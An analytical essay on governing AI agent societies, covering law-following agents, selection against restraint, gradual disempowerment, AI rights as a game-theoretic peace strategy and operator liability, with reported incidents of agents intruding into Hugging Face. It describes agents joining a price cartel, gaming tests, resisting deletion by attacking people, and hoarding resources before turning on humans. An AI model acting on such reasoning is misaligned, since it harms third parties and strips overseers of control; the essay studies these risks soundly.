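Suppose a new seller's agent enters the camera marketplace while the price cartel is running. Every other seller charges 500 for a camera that costs 300 to supply. When a seller charges less, the others give it false bad ratings until buyers avoid it. The market's rules don't cover any of this, but competition law forbids it.

If competition law is among the laws it follows, a law-following agent would set its own price and accept the bad ratings. An agent that takes its standards from the group would soon learn that sellers here do not undercut one another, and would charge 500. It would probably also attack the next seller that cut its price, because members of a group can be punished for failing to punish others. Being better at learning the group's norms would therefore make the agent more useful to the cartel.

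Hadfield's partial answer is that immigrants come under a country's laws as soon as they arrive, and that societies have structured ways of deciding how religious or local rules relate to the general law. A fully competent agent would see the marketplace as part of a country whose courts punish cartels. But if authority depends on what people consult before they punish, the agent's observations may mislead it. No seller in the market consults competition law, and the agent may never have seen a cartel broken up. Somebody would have to tell it in advance that the country's laws override the market's norms, which is the kind of fixed commitment that law-following AI starts from.

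Bad norms can spread this way as easily as good ones. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce mainly because others have done so before. In their model, an agent is sensitive to convention if changing its memories of what others did changes what it does. If someone edited every "hello" in its memory to "duck duck duck", it would start greeting people that way, and the new greeting becomes more likely as the share of edited memories grows. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether the pattern is harmful, so it applies to price-fixing as well as greetings. Each newcomer that conforms also gives the next one more precedent to follow.

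An agent that tried to protect itself by ignoring any rule without an evident benefit would also ignore the silly rules, and so fail at the task Hadfield sets. To an agent in the market, "do not undercut" may look like one more arbitrary custom. An agent that took its standards from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had good evidence that intrusion was normal.

Leibo and colleagues accept that conduct people consider appropriate can be wrong, and they cite slavery as a past example. They suggest that companion chatbots represent the wider society's norms as well as the user's preferences, and lightly rebuke users who violate those norms. This again requires someone to choose which society's norms the chatbot represents.

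An agent that only follows the law may not warn other sellers about a fraudulent buyer, even if that is the custom among sellers, unless a law requires it. It must still interpret norms, because negligence law depends on what a reasonable person would have done. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which both jurors and language models, when judging whether someone should have taken a precaution, gave more weight to how common it was than to its cost or effectiveness. If every seller in the market stopped testing cameras before sale, a law-following agent might come to regard selling untested cameras as reasonable.

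### Unjust, conflicting and ill-fitting laws

The most obvious objection to law-following agents is that laws can be unjust. A related objection, made in an early online discussion of the proposal, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, is that an agent that follows human preferences will obey any plainly good law anyway, so developers might do better to directly encode what people want. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant that agents should follow all laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it.

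The later article's better reply is that someone has to decide what people want. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 after the company had tuned it to show a range of people, and critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their models. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. O'Keefe and colleagues want law to be the main constraint when a user's wishes are not enough, but they would still let agents reason about morality.

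This reply holds only to the extent that the legislature is democratic. Law-following agents would obstruct a dictator who had to break the law to take power, but they would be much less of an obstacle to one who changed the law first. Strict obedience can also cause trouble in a democracy. Mass disobedience helped to end Prohibition, and perfectly obedient agents would never signal opposition to a law in that way. Legislators write some rules without expecting full enforcement, and people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly. They accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for law to develop, but do not settle how much. They also do not want one judge's mistaken ruling to redirect every agent at once, so they suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear disputes about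 the law for agents.

Conflicts between jurisdictions have received less attention. The woman who buys the camera may live in one country, the dealer in another, and the company that owns the market in a third. Requiring agents only to avoid core crimes helps, since fraud and extortion are illegal almost everywhere, but privacy and consumer law vary widely. Courts have rules for deciding which country's law applies, but applying them takes months, and an agent may have only seconds. Hadfield proposes digital institutions that agents could query in real time to learn whether an action is acceptable. For cross-border sales, governments would still have to agree on which country's law those institutions should apply.

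Applying the law to agents is also difficult because legislators wrote it for people. Many offences depend on what someone knew or intended, and scholars disagree about whether an AI system has intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer intentions from outward evidence, even for corporations. Courts could examine an agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning, though that record may not reflect how the agent actually reached its decision. For some purposes, intent may not matter. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it has intentions. Dropping intent altogether would turn honest mistakes into offences, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

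Their proposal would also impose legal duties on agents without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to a similar arrangement in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. Some workshop participants thought duties would be unworkable without at least a few rights, such as a right to appeal, and others feared that blaming agents would draw attention away from their developers.

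### Who would build such agents

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to follow the law by default. Current training methods fail often enough that even a developer who wants a law-abiding agent can't be sure of getting one. Some customers will also prefer an agent that is willing to break the law for them, because a law-abiding one would refuse some of their requests.

Their remedies are institutional. A government agency might have to show that an agent passes a test of lawfulness before deploying it. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a credential proving it had passed, and AI chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents. So external rules are needed to produce the disposition to comply, which is itself supposed to make external rules workable. This isn't circular, since testing agents once before deployment may take less work than policing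 everything they do afterwards. But a certificate only records how an agent behaved during a test, and agents can behave differently among other agents.

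## The case that agent societies slip out of human hands by default

If an agent that cuts corners earns more than a law-abiding one, its operator has a reason to run more copies of it, and rival operators have a reason to switch to it. Pessimists about agent societies think such pressures operate everywhere, so people will lose control unless they keep working against them.

There are two main arguments that agent societies slip out of human control by default, even if no agent rebels. One is that competition gradually removes agents that show restraint from the population. The other is that people lose the power to correct the population as they hand agents the work that gave them that power.

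### Why restraint may decline

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving a harbour. A radio message reports whales and tells them to turn back. Ninety do, some because the captain can't bear to hurt the animals and some because he fears a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back the next time.

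A captain with a conscience might keep turning back for years, but an operator may replace an agent with the same scruples sooner, because the operator can compare results at the end of the month and switch to a copy of an agent that brought in more.

The argument has four premises: agents differ in how restrained they are, new agents resemble the ones they were copied from, restraint lowers performance, and operators keep and copy whatever performs best. If all four hold, restrained agents make up a smaller share of the population every round, even if no agent ever learns. Agents can also change from experience, which is the kind of change addressed by a theorem about isolated societies of self-evolving agents (those that alter their own memory, tools or weights).

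Restrained boats could fall from 90% of all boats to half in about 43 rounds. Suppose that a restrained boat does 5% worse per round than an unrestrained one, and that each type's numbers grow or shrink in proportion to its results. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained boats starts at 9 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 each round, so after *t* rounds it is 9 × 0.95ᵗ. The two types are equally common when 0.95ᵗ = 1/9, which gives *t* = ln 9 / −ln 0.95 ≈ 43.

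The decline is slow at first. After ten rounds, 84% of the boats are still restrained, and an inspector could reasonably conclude that little has changed. After 86 rounds, only about 10% are restrained. Screening the boats more carefully at the start delays the decline but doesn't reverse it. If only one boat in a hundred were unrestrained initially, half would be unrestrained after about 90 rounds.

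The 43 rounds would take about ten months if operators choose between agents weekly, and 43 years if they choose once a year.

A penalty can reverse the direction. Let an unrestrained boat earn 100 per round and a restrained one 95.

| Expected penalty per round | Net result of an unrestrained boat | Share of restrained boats, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Falls to 50% in about 43 rounds |
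| 4 | 96 | Falls to 50% in about 210 rounds |
| 5 | 95 | Stays at 90% |
| 10 | 90 | Rises to 99% in about 44 rounds |

The threshold is the same as in *pS* ≥ *G*, but here the agents don't have to understand or care about the penalty. Fines only have to reduce an operator's earnings, so that the operator stops copying the agents that incur them.

A fixed number of inspectors can catch only so many unrestrained boats, so whether restraint spreads or declines also depends on how many there already are. If the inspectors catch one per round and fine it 100, restraint spreads while there are fewer than twenty such boats and declines once there are more. Enforcement therefore takes far fewer inspectors if it starts while most agents still comply.

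The 5% is only an illustration, and the real disadvantage of restraint probably varies a lot between tasks. Honesty may not disadvantage an agent that summarises documents at all, but it could considerably disadvantage one that negotiates prices.

### The evolutionary argument

This form of the argument goes back to Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He took three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't mention genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to things like web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. He expects AI agents to evolve much faster than living things because evolution depends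 on the number of generations, and operators can produce new generations of software very quickly.

Browsers mostly improved under this pressure, so the three conditions don't show that selection will produce harmful agents. Hendrycks argues that it will because agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that would be useful and nobody would notice. Even rare violations could give it an advantage. Hendrycks thinks selection will also favour agents that only seem useful, that gather resources, or that are inconvenient to switch off.

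Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", but he uses the word unusually broadly, for any behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of people, whether or not the agent intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. By his definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish even if it has no concept of a human. This makes the prediction that agents will be selfish easier to accept, but also less alarming than it sounds.

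Greater freedom can also be a disadvantage, since a reputation for cheating drives away trading partners. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity and reputation can make even selfish agents cooperate, but only with those who have something to offer. He expects very capable agents to find one another useful and people much less so, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship would also favor cooperation among agents over cooperation with people, because agents resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Agents could then be honest with one another while cheating people, so a high level of cooperation among them would not be evidence that they obey human rules.

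His historical evidence is that developers have already traded safety for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing millions of games and became far stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. This history supports the premise that developers tend to give up a safety property when keeping it would reduce performance. It is weaker evidence that agents become deceptive or power-hungry, since opacity is a different trait and the developers chose it knowingly.

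### A state of nature for agents

The worked example shows that a large enough penalty would solve the problem, but somebody has to impose it. Bariach and Law think that agents risk living in a "digital state of nature", where an agent can infer little about how others will act from its own good intentions, and nobody reliably enforces reasonable norms. They take the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them live in constant strife. His remedy was a sovereign to whom everyone gives up some freedom. Bariach and Law therefore want people to invest in the conditions under which agents meet as seriously as they invest in training each model. However well developers train their own agents, some other agents in a shared environment will have different values or none at all.

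The comparison with Hobbes fits less well inside a single marketplace, where agents already have something like a sovereign because the owner can suspend them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the woman's agent ran on one platform and the camera dealer's on another, each platform could keep order among its own agents and still leave her without a refund.

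Hendrycks considers a sovereign made partly of AI systems. In his "AI Leviathan", many agents with different goals would join forces, with human help, against any agent that tried to seize power. This works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. The members might also collude against people, so he wants them to remain dependent on humans, perhaps by designing them so that they need human wellbeing to function. He admits that this dependence would be artificial and that the agents may eventually evolve a way around it.

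### Gradual disempowerment

The pessimists' second argument is that our existing institutions also rely on this kind of dependence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. None of these systems has ever been able to run without people, so each has had to keep them alive, reasonably skilled and at least somewhat willing to take part.

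Given this premise, the argument goes, organisations that keep using people will lose to those that don't if AI systems become cheaper or better than people in nearly every role. As people leave these roles, economies, states and cultures stop depending on them, which weakens both people's deliberate influence and their less visible influence. All three can then move away from what people want, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked throughout.

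You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money mostly because someone pays you to work. Kulveit and colleagues reported that consumer spending made up about 70% of American GDP, and that payments for labour had stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, wages no longer give most people influence over what the economy produces. Strikes also lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with software.

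Several pressures push employers to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI worker in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to people but mostly not to AI systems. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes the jobs disappear sooner.

Early economic gains could be misleading. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

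**The state.** Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced. This gave them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order and a population that might revolt. Automated forces remove the risk of refusal, and automated surveillance could detect a revolt before it starts. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI henchmen for similar reasons, but their main concern is unlawful orders. Kulveit and colleagues think a government could also come to neglect its citizens without breaking any law.

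Their main evidence about taxes comes from "rentier states", which depend on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to governments that would depend on revenue from AI, and urges them to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about voters. Norway is a partial counterexample. It earns a lot from oil and is still a responsive democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. But Norway also continued to need its citizens' work and taxes, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen to a government that needed neither.

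Culture has so far depended on people to remember ideas and customs and pass them on. Some harmful ones spread anyway, but those that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. Agents that write, recommend and remember could keep an idea in circulation even if it doesn't benefit people.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, can behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case shows only that a pattern can be unusually easy for models to reproduce. A convention that spread entirely among agents would be a better example.

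### How the three systems weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can run in either direction, so a failing system can harm a healthy one instead of being corrected by it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people can similarly pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, then spend the higher profits on more of both.

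Even well-intentioned fixes can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People regain spending power, but the state gains leverage over them because they depend on it for income, and they lose leverage over the state because it no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power but leave the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

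The same thing could happen on a small scale in the camera marketplace. At first, small dealers might pay most of the fees, so the owner listens to them and gives them seats on the committee that approves new rules. Some years later, ten automated trading firms might pay nine-tenths of the fees. The dealers would still have their seats under the same constitutional rules, but the owner would lose little by ignoring them.

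Penalties can stop selection against restraint if somebody is willing and able to impose them. Gradual disempowerment would leave people less able to do so, which makes the two arguments stronger together.

### Breeding agents for obedience

The main published reply to Hendrycks is that people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that this kind of selection must favour selfish agents. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want, such as docility. Buyers could choose obedient agents in the same way, even in a ruthless market.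 In the example of the boats, their argument implies that restraint is not a disadvantage overall, because customers may pay extra for it.

Boudry and Hendrycks disagree less than it first appears. In a later article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in living things. He and Hendrycks disagree about whether the choices of buyers and developers make AI development a different kind of process from Darwinian selection.

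Hendrycks anticipated the objection and replied that competition limits what people can choose, so a company that selects the most competitive agent has the same effect as natural selection. People also can't select against a trait they can't see. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran, and a capable agent might do something similar. By the time a fault appears, people may also be too dependent on the agent to remove it.

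Domestication is a good reply when the restraint protects an agent's own user. Nobody wants an agent that steals from them, so buyers will select against such agents as far as they can detect the theft. But many buyers would be happy with an agent that overcharges strangers on their behalf. Breeders have produced guard dogs that are gentle with their owners and attack everyone else, and a market left to itself may produce similar agents. Restraint towards outsiders has to come from someone who represents them, usually a government. The domestication reply therefore depends on governments staying answerable to people, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

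### Voting without working

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, answers that doubt. It argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the profits of automation, especially to those who lose their jobs. This contradicts the premise that people's influence rests mainly on their labour.

Pensioners show that a group can keep political power without its own labour. Most of them do little paid work, yet elected governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. However, other people still staff the courts, the tax offices and the army, and those people expect to retire one day. It's less clear that governments would still respond to voters if nobody's work mattered.

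Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less and less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to propose laws, draft them and explain what existing law means. Voters could still dismiss the politicians, but neither group would understand the decisions well enough to change them, much like the marketplace committee that signs hundreds of drafts a week. Formal rights would still be valuable, since people can't use a power they have given up, but people would also need officials and advisers who could follow what the agents were doing.

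### Time for reform

Another reply is that replacement will be slow enough for institutions to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly, but they think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The idea builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society without acting as an independent species.

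Kapoor and colleagues also point to a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has advanced rapidly. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They still think existing institutions need serious reforms, and they call for more resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

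Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this, since their scenario is gradual by design. But Kapoor and colleagues deny that replacement will outpace people's ability to respond. Slow change gives people more time, though legislatures and regulators are slow too, so the outcome depends on whether they reform faster than companies automate. New firms could also use agents from the start, avoiding the reorganisation that holds older firms back. A slow-changing economy is even less help against selection inside an agent population, where operators may replace their agents every week.

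*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. AI depends on chip factories and power grids, which need stable politics and a working economy. If disempowerment disrupted either, it might slow the AI progress that was causing it, though few people would want to regain control that way.

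If there is time for reform, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. This problem is especially severe for proposals to ban large agent populations. Countries that accept strict limits may also fall behind those that don't, and no government has authority over all of them.

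## Legal standing for agents, or liability for their operators

If an AI agent defrauds a buyer today, the buyer has to find a person or company to sue, because the agent can't own money or appear in court. Some legal scholars would give capable AI systems rights and property that they could lose. Others would continue to hold the people who run agents liable for the harm the agents cause.

### Peace through trade

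The most developed argument for legal standing concerns human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and capable AI systems towards conflict. An owner may lawfully delete a system whose goals differ somewhat from the owner's, and has a reason to, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. Deletion would end the system's pursuit of its goals, so the system has a reason to disable the owner and anyone who might help the owner, including the police and the army.

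They model this as a game between people and AIs, in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. People attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AIs attack by permanently disabling people. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

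Whatever people do, the AIs gain by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact size.

Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. Deterrence requires *pS* ≥ *G*, where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is its severity, and *G* is the gain from the offense, and *S* is zero for an AI with nothing more to lose.

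A right against deletion helps only in some versions of the game. It has to give an obedient AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and still let people keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. This is possible if people can extract 5,000 from AIs that don't resist, since they can give back 1,500 and keep 3,500, but no transfer works if they can extract only 3,999. People also lose whatever the right gives AIs, so AIs would have reason to doubt that people will respect it for long.

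Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Salib and Goldstein value each completed deal at 3 for each side and the most profitable attack at 5,000, but trade can continue while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. AIs would also need property rights, to keep what they earn, and a right to sue anyone who damages them.

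| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs keep trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

A side no longer benefits from attacking a trading partner, but it still does better to attack if it expects to be attacked. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, peace and war, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach.

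The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. Let *V* be what each side would earn from lasting trade, and *q* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading earns *qV* on average, and attacking earns 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if *q* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). When *V* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. When *V* is 10,000, 17% is enough. Rights therefore make peace possible, but that peace is fragile unless both sides expect trade to be lasting and profitable. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant rights before AIs become dangerous, because giving up some control while people still have it would be a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

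### What the game assumes

The figure of 1,667 deals holds only if a deal far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals are needed, but sometimes no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d* in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%.

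For players who trade once a day, this allows a discount of about 20% a year, which is generous. But *d* also has to include the chance that trade will stop. An agent that trades daily and expects its operator to replace it after about a year can expect to earn only about 1,100, so it would still do better to attack. Rights would have to stop operators from routinely replacing agents whenever a better model appears, as they do now.

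The argument also applies only to AIs of moderate power. People can control a weaker system without offering it anything, and a much stronger one could defeat people with little loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein put the systems of their day in the weaker group, since a company could turn GPT-4 off instantly. Their account implies that while people can still control agents, rights would add little to safety beyond showing what people intend to do later.

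Even moderately powerful AIs need a reason to keep trading with people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and can do every job better than a human. If it is short of computer chips, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because repair robots would need chips that it could use to find primes. If it is short of energy, it does better to seize the power stations, because people use energy it needs. Even if the AI kept the peace in that case, people might not be safe, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

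Treating all AIs as one player is reasonable if they are copies of one system with one goal. But in an agent society with many operators, one agent might attack while thousands of others trade peacefully, and people might respond by shutting them all down. Each agent's reason to stay peaceful would then depend on how the other agents behave.

### Making operators pay

Agents make poor defendants because their operators can empty their accounts and delete them. Suppose a camera dealer gives its agent an account containing 1,000. The agent sells twenty broken cameras for 500 each and passes the 10,000 to the dealer, who then deletes the agent. If only the agent were liable, the buyers would share at most 1,000, and the dealer could start again with a new copy. The dealer, unlike the deleted agent, can be identified and has assets the buyers could claim. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre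 (2026) oppose personhood for AI and recommend control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, already offers a model. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it has forbidden. A merchant has to honour a deal made by a representative who appeared to have authority. By the same logic, the dealer would have to honour any discount its agent offered. But employers usually escape liability when an employee abandons the job to pursue their own purposes, and OpenAI might argue that its agents did this when they left a test to break into Hugging Face. Legislators could rule out that defence by making operators liable for anything an agent does with the computers and passwords they gave it.

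Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. Strict liability removes that requirement. It already applies to companies that blast rock with explosives, which generally have to pay for the damage however careful they were. Suppose each deal an agent makes earns its operator 15 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing a stranger 20,000. The expected harm is 20 per deal, so an operator would stop under strict liability but could carry on under negligence law if it took reasonable care.

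Some harms are too large for any operator to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whom Salib and Goldstein cite, would add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe, since nobody could collect compensation after the catastrophe itself. Governments could also require operators to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for those with bad records. But insurers prefer independent risks, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

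A bond works even if the operator disappears. The operator deposits money with the marketplace before its agent may trade, and gets it back after a period without complaints. Deleting the agent doesn't release the deposit. Like any other penalty, the bond has to satisfy *pS* ≥ *G*. At 400 per agent, a firm with a thousand agents would have to deposit 400,000, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones.

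### A shortage that nobody caused

These mechanisms all need an operator whose agent caused the harm, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, 400 pharmacies might each use an agent to buy a medicine from the same wholesaler. Each agent normally orders 20 packs a week, or 8,000 in total, and the wholesaler has 10,000 in stock. After news of a factory delay, every agent sensibly orders an extra 20 packs, which brings the total to 16,000. The wholesaler fills orders as they arrive, so the first 250 pharmacies receive 40 packs each and the other 150 receive none. A patient at one of those 150 misses her medicine and is hospitalized.

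She would probably lose a negligence case against any of the pharmacies, because ordering one extra week's supply was prudent. Under strict liability she would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to show that a particular pharmacy caused her injury. If any one pharmacy had ordered only its usual 20 packs, the shortage would have been almost the same.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES could not identify which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let her sue the drug's manufacturers anyway, each for a share of the damages based on its share of the market. But those manufacturers had all sold the same harmful drug, whereas none of the pharmacies did anything harmful by itself.

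A compensation fund could pay the patient without a finding of fault. If her treatment cost 60,000, each pharmacy would contribute 150. The fund would not prevent the next shortage unless it also charged for extra orders when stocks were low.

The best defendant is probably the wholesaler, the only party that could see all the orders. A limit of 25 packs per pharmacy would have kept the total to 10,000 and given everyone their usual supply. A court might well find the wholesaler negligent for not setting such a limit, especially if a similar shortage had happened before. Legal standing for the agents would not have helped, since they broke no contract and violated nobody's rights.

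### The law in late 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The complaint alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state accuses the defendants of unlawful business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, or interfering with rights that a community shares. Because these claims concern OpenAI's own conduct, the court does not have to decide whether an agent can commit a crime.

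California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

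The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and these demands may matter more. This is an easy case for operator liability in one respect, because the agents had a single, wealthy operator.

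The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That wording would make it harder for a developer to argue that an agent had acted on its own. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

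Both proposals target developers, who may be different companies from the operators. A camera dealer chooses its agent's instructions, but another firm trained the model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the same problem in the European Union, which has struggled to assign responsibility among the companies involved, and the gaps that remain since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injuries and damaged property, not for purely financial losses such as an inflated price.

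Several American states have rejected personhood for AI, including Idaho and Utah, which did so by statute in 2022 and 2024. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). It would also prevent people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI to commit a crime. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be an inventor under the Patent Act, but it did not rule on personhood in general.

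These laws may still let software exercise legal rights through a company. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki that someone could form a limited liability company and put software in charge of it. The software could then use the company's rights to own property and make contracts. A statute that says only that AI is not a person might not prevent this, because the legal person would be the company.

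### Objections and replies

Supporters of legal standing object that fining an operator doesn't deter an agent that is willing to defy its operator. In Salib and Goldstein's game, agents are dangerous because they fear deletion, so heavier liability could make them more dangerous by giving operators another reason to delete any agent they distrust.

Supporters of operator liability can reply that it influences companies earlier, when they decide what to build and release. A company that expects to be liable for an uncontrollable agent has a reason not to run one. Salib and Goldstein would welcome stronger liability for people who misuse AI, but they expect laws aimed only at people to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. The reply is therefore strongest while companies can still predict what their agents will do, and OpenAI's testing record suggests they often can't.

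The best objection to legal standing is that it would let AIs gain power by accumulating wealth. An AI could trade peacefully for years, buy chips and influence, and attack once it no longer needed people. Rights would then have postponed the conflict and made it harder for humans to survive. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, so they would attach duties to the rights. AIs would be barred from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Such penalties could deter an AI that had property to lose, unless it could first transfer the property to a copy of itself.

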